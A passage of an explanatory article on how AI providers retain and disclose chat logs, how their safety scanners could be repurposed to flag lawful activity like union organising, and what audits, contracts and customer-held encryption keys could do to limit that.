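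A further order in October 2025 ended, as of 26 September, OpenAI's general duty to preserve new logs, but the logs it had already set aside remained available for the lawsuit. The court later required OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. People who had deleted their conversations had no control over these decisions.

According to the article, neither AI company has addressed whether someone suing it could obtain logs stored on a customer's servers. US courts can generally order a party to produce records it controls, even if someone else holds them. If the customer holds the encryption keys, it should be harder to argue that the provider controls the records, but lawyers could still demand the records from the customer.

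### Pointing the scanner at something else

Another objection is that an alert can be correct but flag something nobody should have been looking for. A scanner built to find biological weapons could also be used to find union organising, leaked documents or criticism of a government. Critics raised the same objection to Apple's photo scanning, and it is arguably stronger for a language model. Apple would have needed fingerprints of new images, whereas a provider might only need to add a sentence to a model's instructions. Anthropic's summarising system has already flagged a kind of harm that its instructions didn't mention. This is useful for safety, but it also shows that such a system can go beyond its instructions.

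In Global Security Mag's *Palantir, Nvidia and Booz Allen restrict AI models over data security concerns*, Donald McFarlane, a board member of Xcape, compares data held by an AI provider to a bailment, a legal relationship in which someone looks after another person's property. He argues that the provider should use the data only for the agreed purpose. John Strand, owner of Black Hills Information Security, responds to the complaints about 30-day retention by calling logging a fundamental part of security. They could both be right, since McFarlane's rule would allow security logs used only for security.

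The safety rules for OpenAI's consumer service have widened. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that ChatGPT will withhold practical details about weapons from teenagers even if they show no sign of violent intent. Many parents would welcome that, but it means the topic alone can now trigger a restriction. Rijo also notes that OpenAI gave no baseline for the referrals, so readers can't tell whether the number is rising or how many people OpenAI considered reporting.

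A published list of categories would make some expansion visible. Anthropic and OpenAI already give examples of what they look for, but neither has disclosed its specific criteria for what counts as unsafe, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*. A list would reveal a new category such as "political activity", but not that a provider had stretched "stolen data" from a thief with patients' records to a journalist with leaked documents. Publishing the number of alerts in each category would help, because people would ask about a jump from 50 to 5,000. Publishing the exact criteria, however, would help attackers avoid them.

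Outside auditors could examine the criteria in confidence and test the scanner with harmless accounts that discuss strikes, protests or leaked documents. They would need many accounts, because even if 3,000 produced no alerts, the actual false alarm rate could still be 0.1%, enough to flag 1,000 of every million innocent users. If 30,000 produced no alerts, the auditors could rule out a rate much above 1 in 10,000. They would also have to test the version customers use and repeat the tests after each update. When the article appeared, neither company had published an independent audit of its design.

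Contracts could limit how the provider uses alerts, for example by forbidding it to use them for advertising or to pass them to the police except in defined emergencies. EU law already restricts using personal data for a purpose incompatible with the one for which a company collected it. But a new law or a court order could override a contract. A technical limit, such as sealed hardware that permits only a fixed list of alerts, would make it harder to change the list quietly, but a government could still openly demand a new one.

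Customers who control the keys can also protect themselves by stopping the scans if they object to a change. They would then probably lose access to the most capable models, so the threat is most credible from a large bank whose business the provider wants to keep. The clinic can't stop the scans because the bookkeeping company holds the keys.
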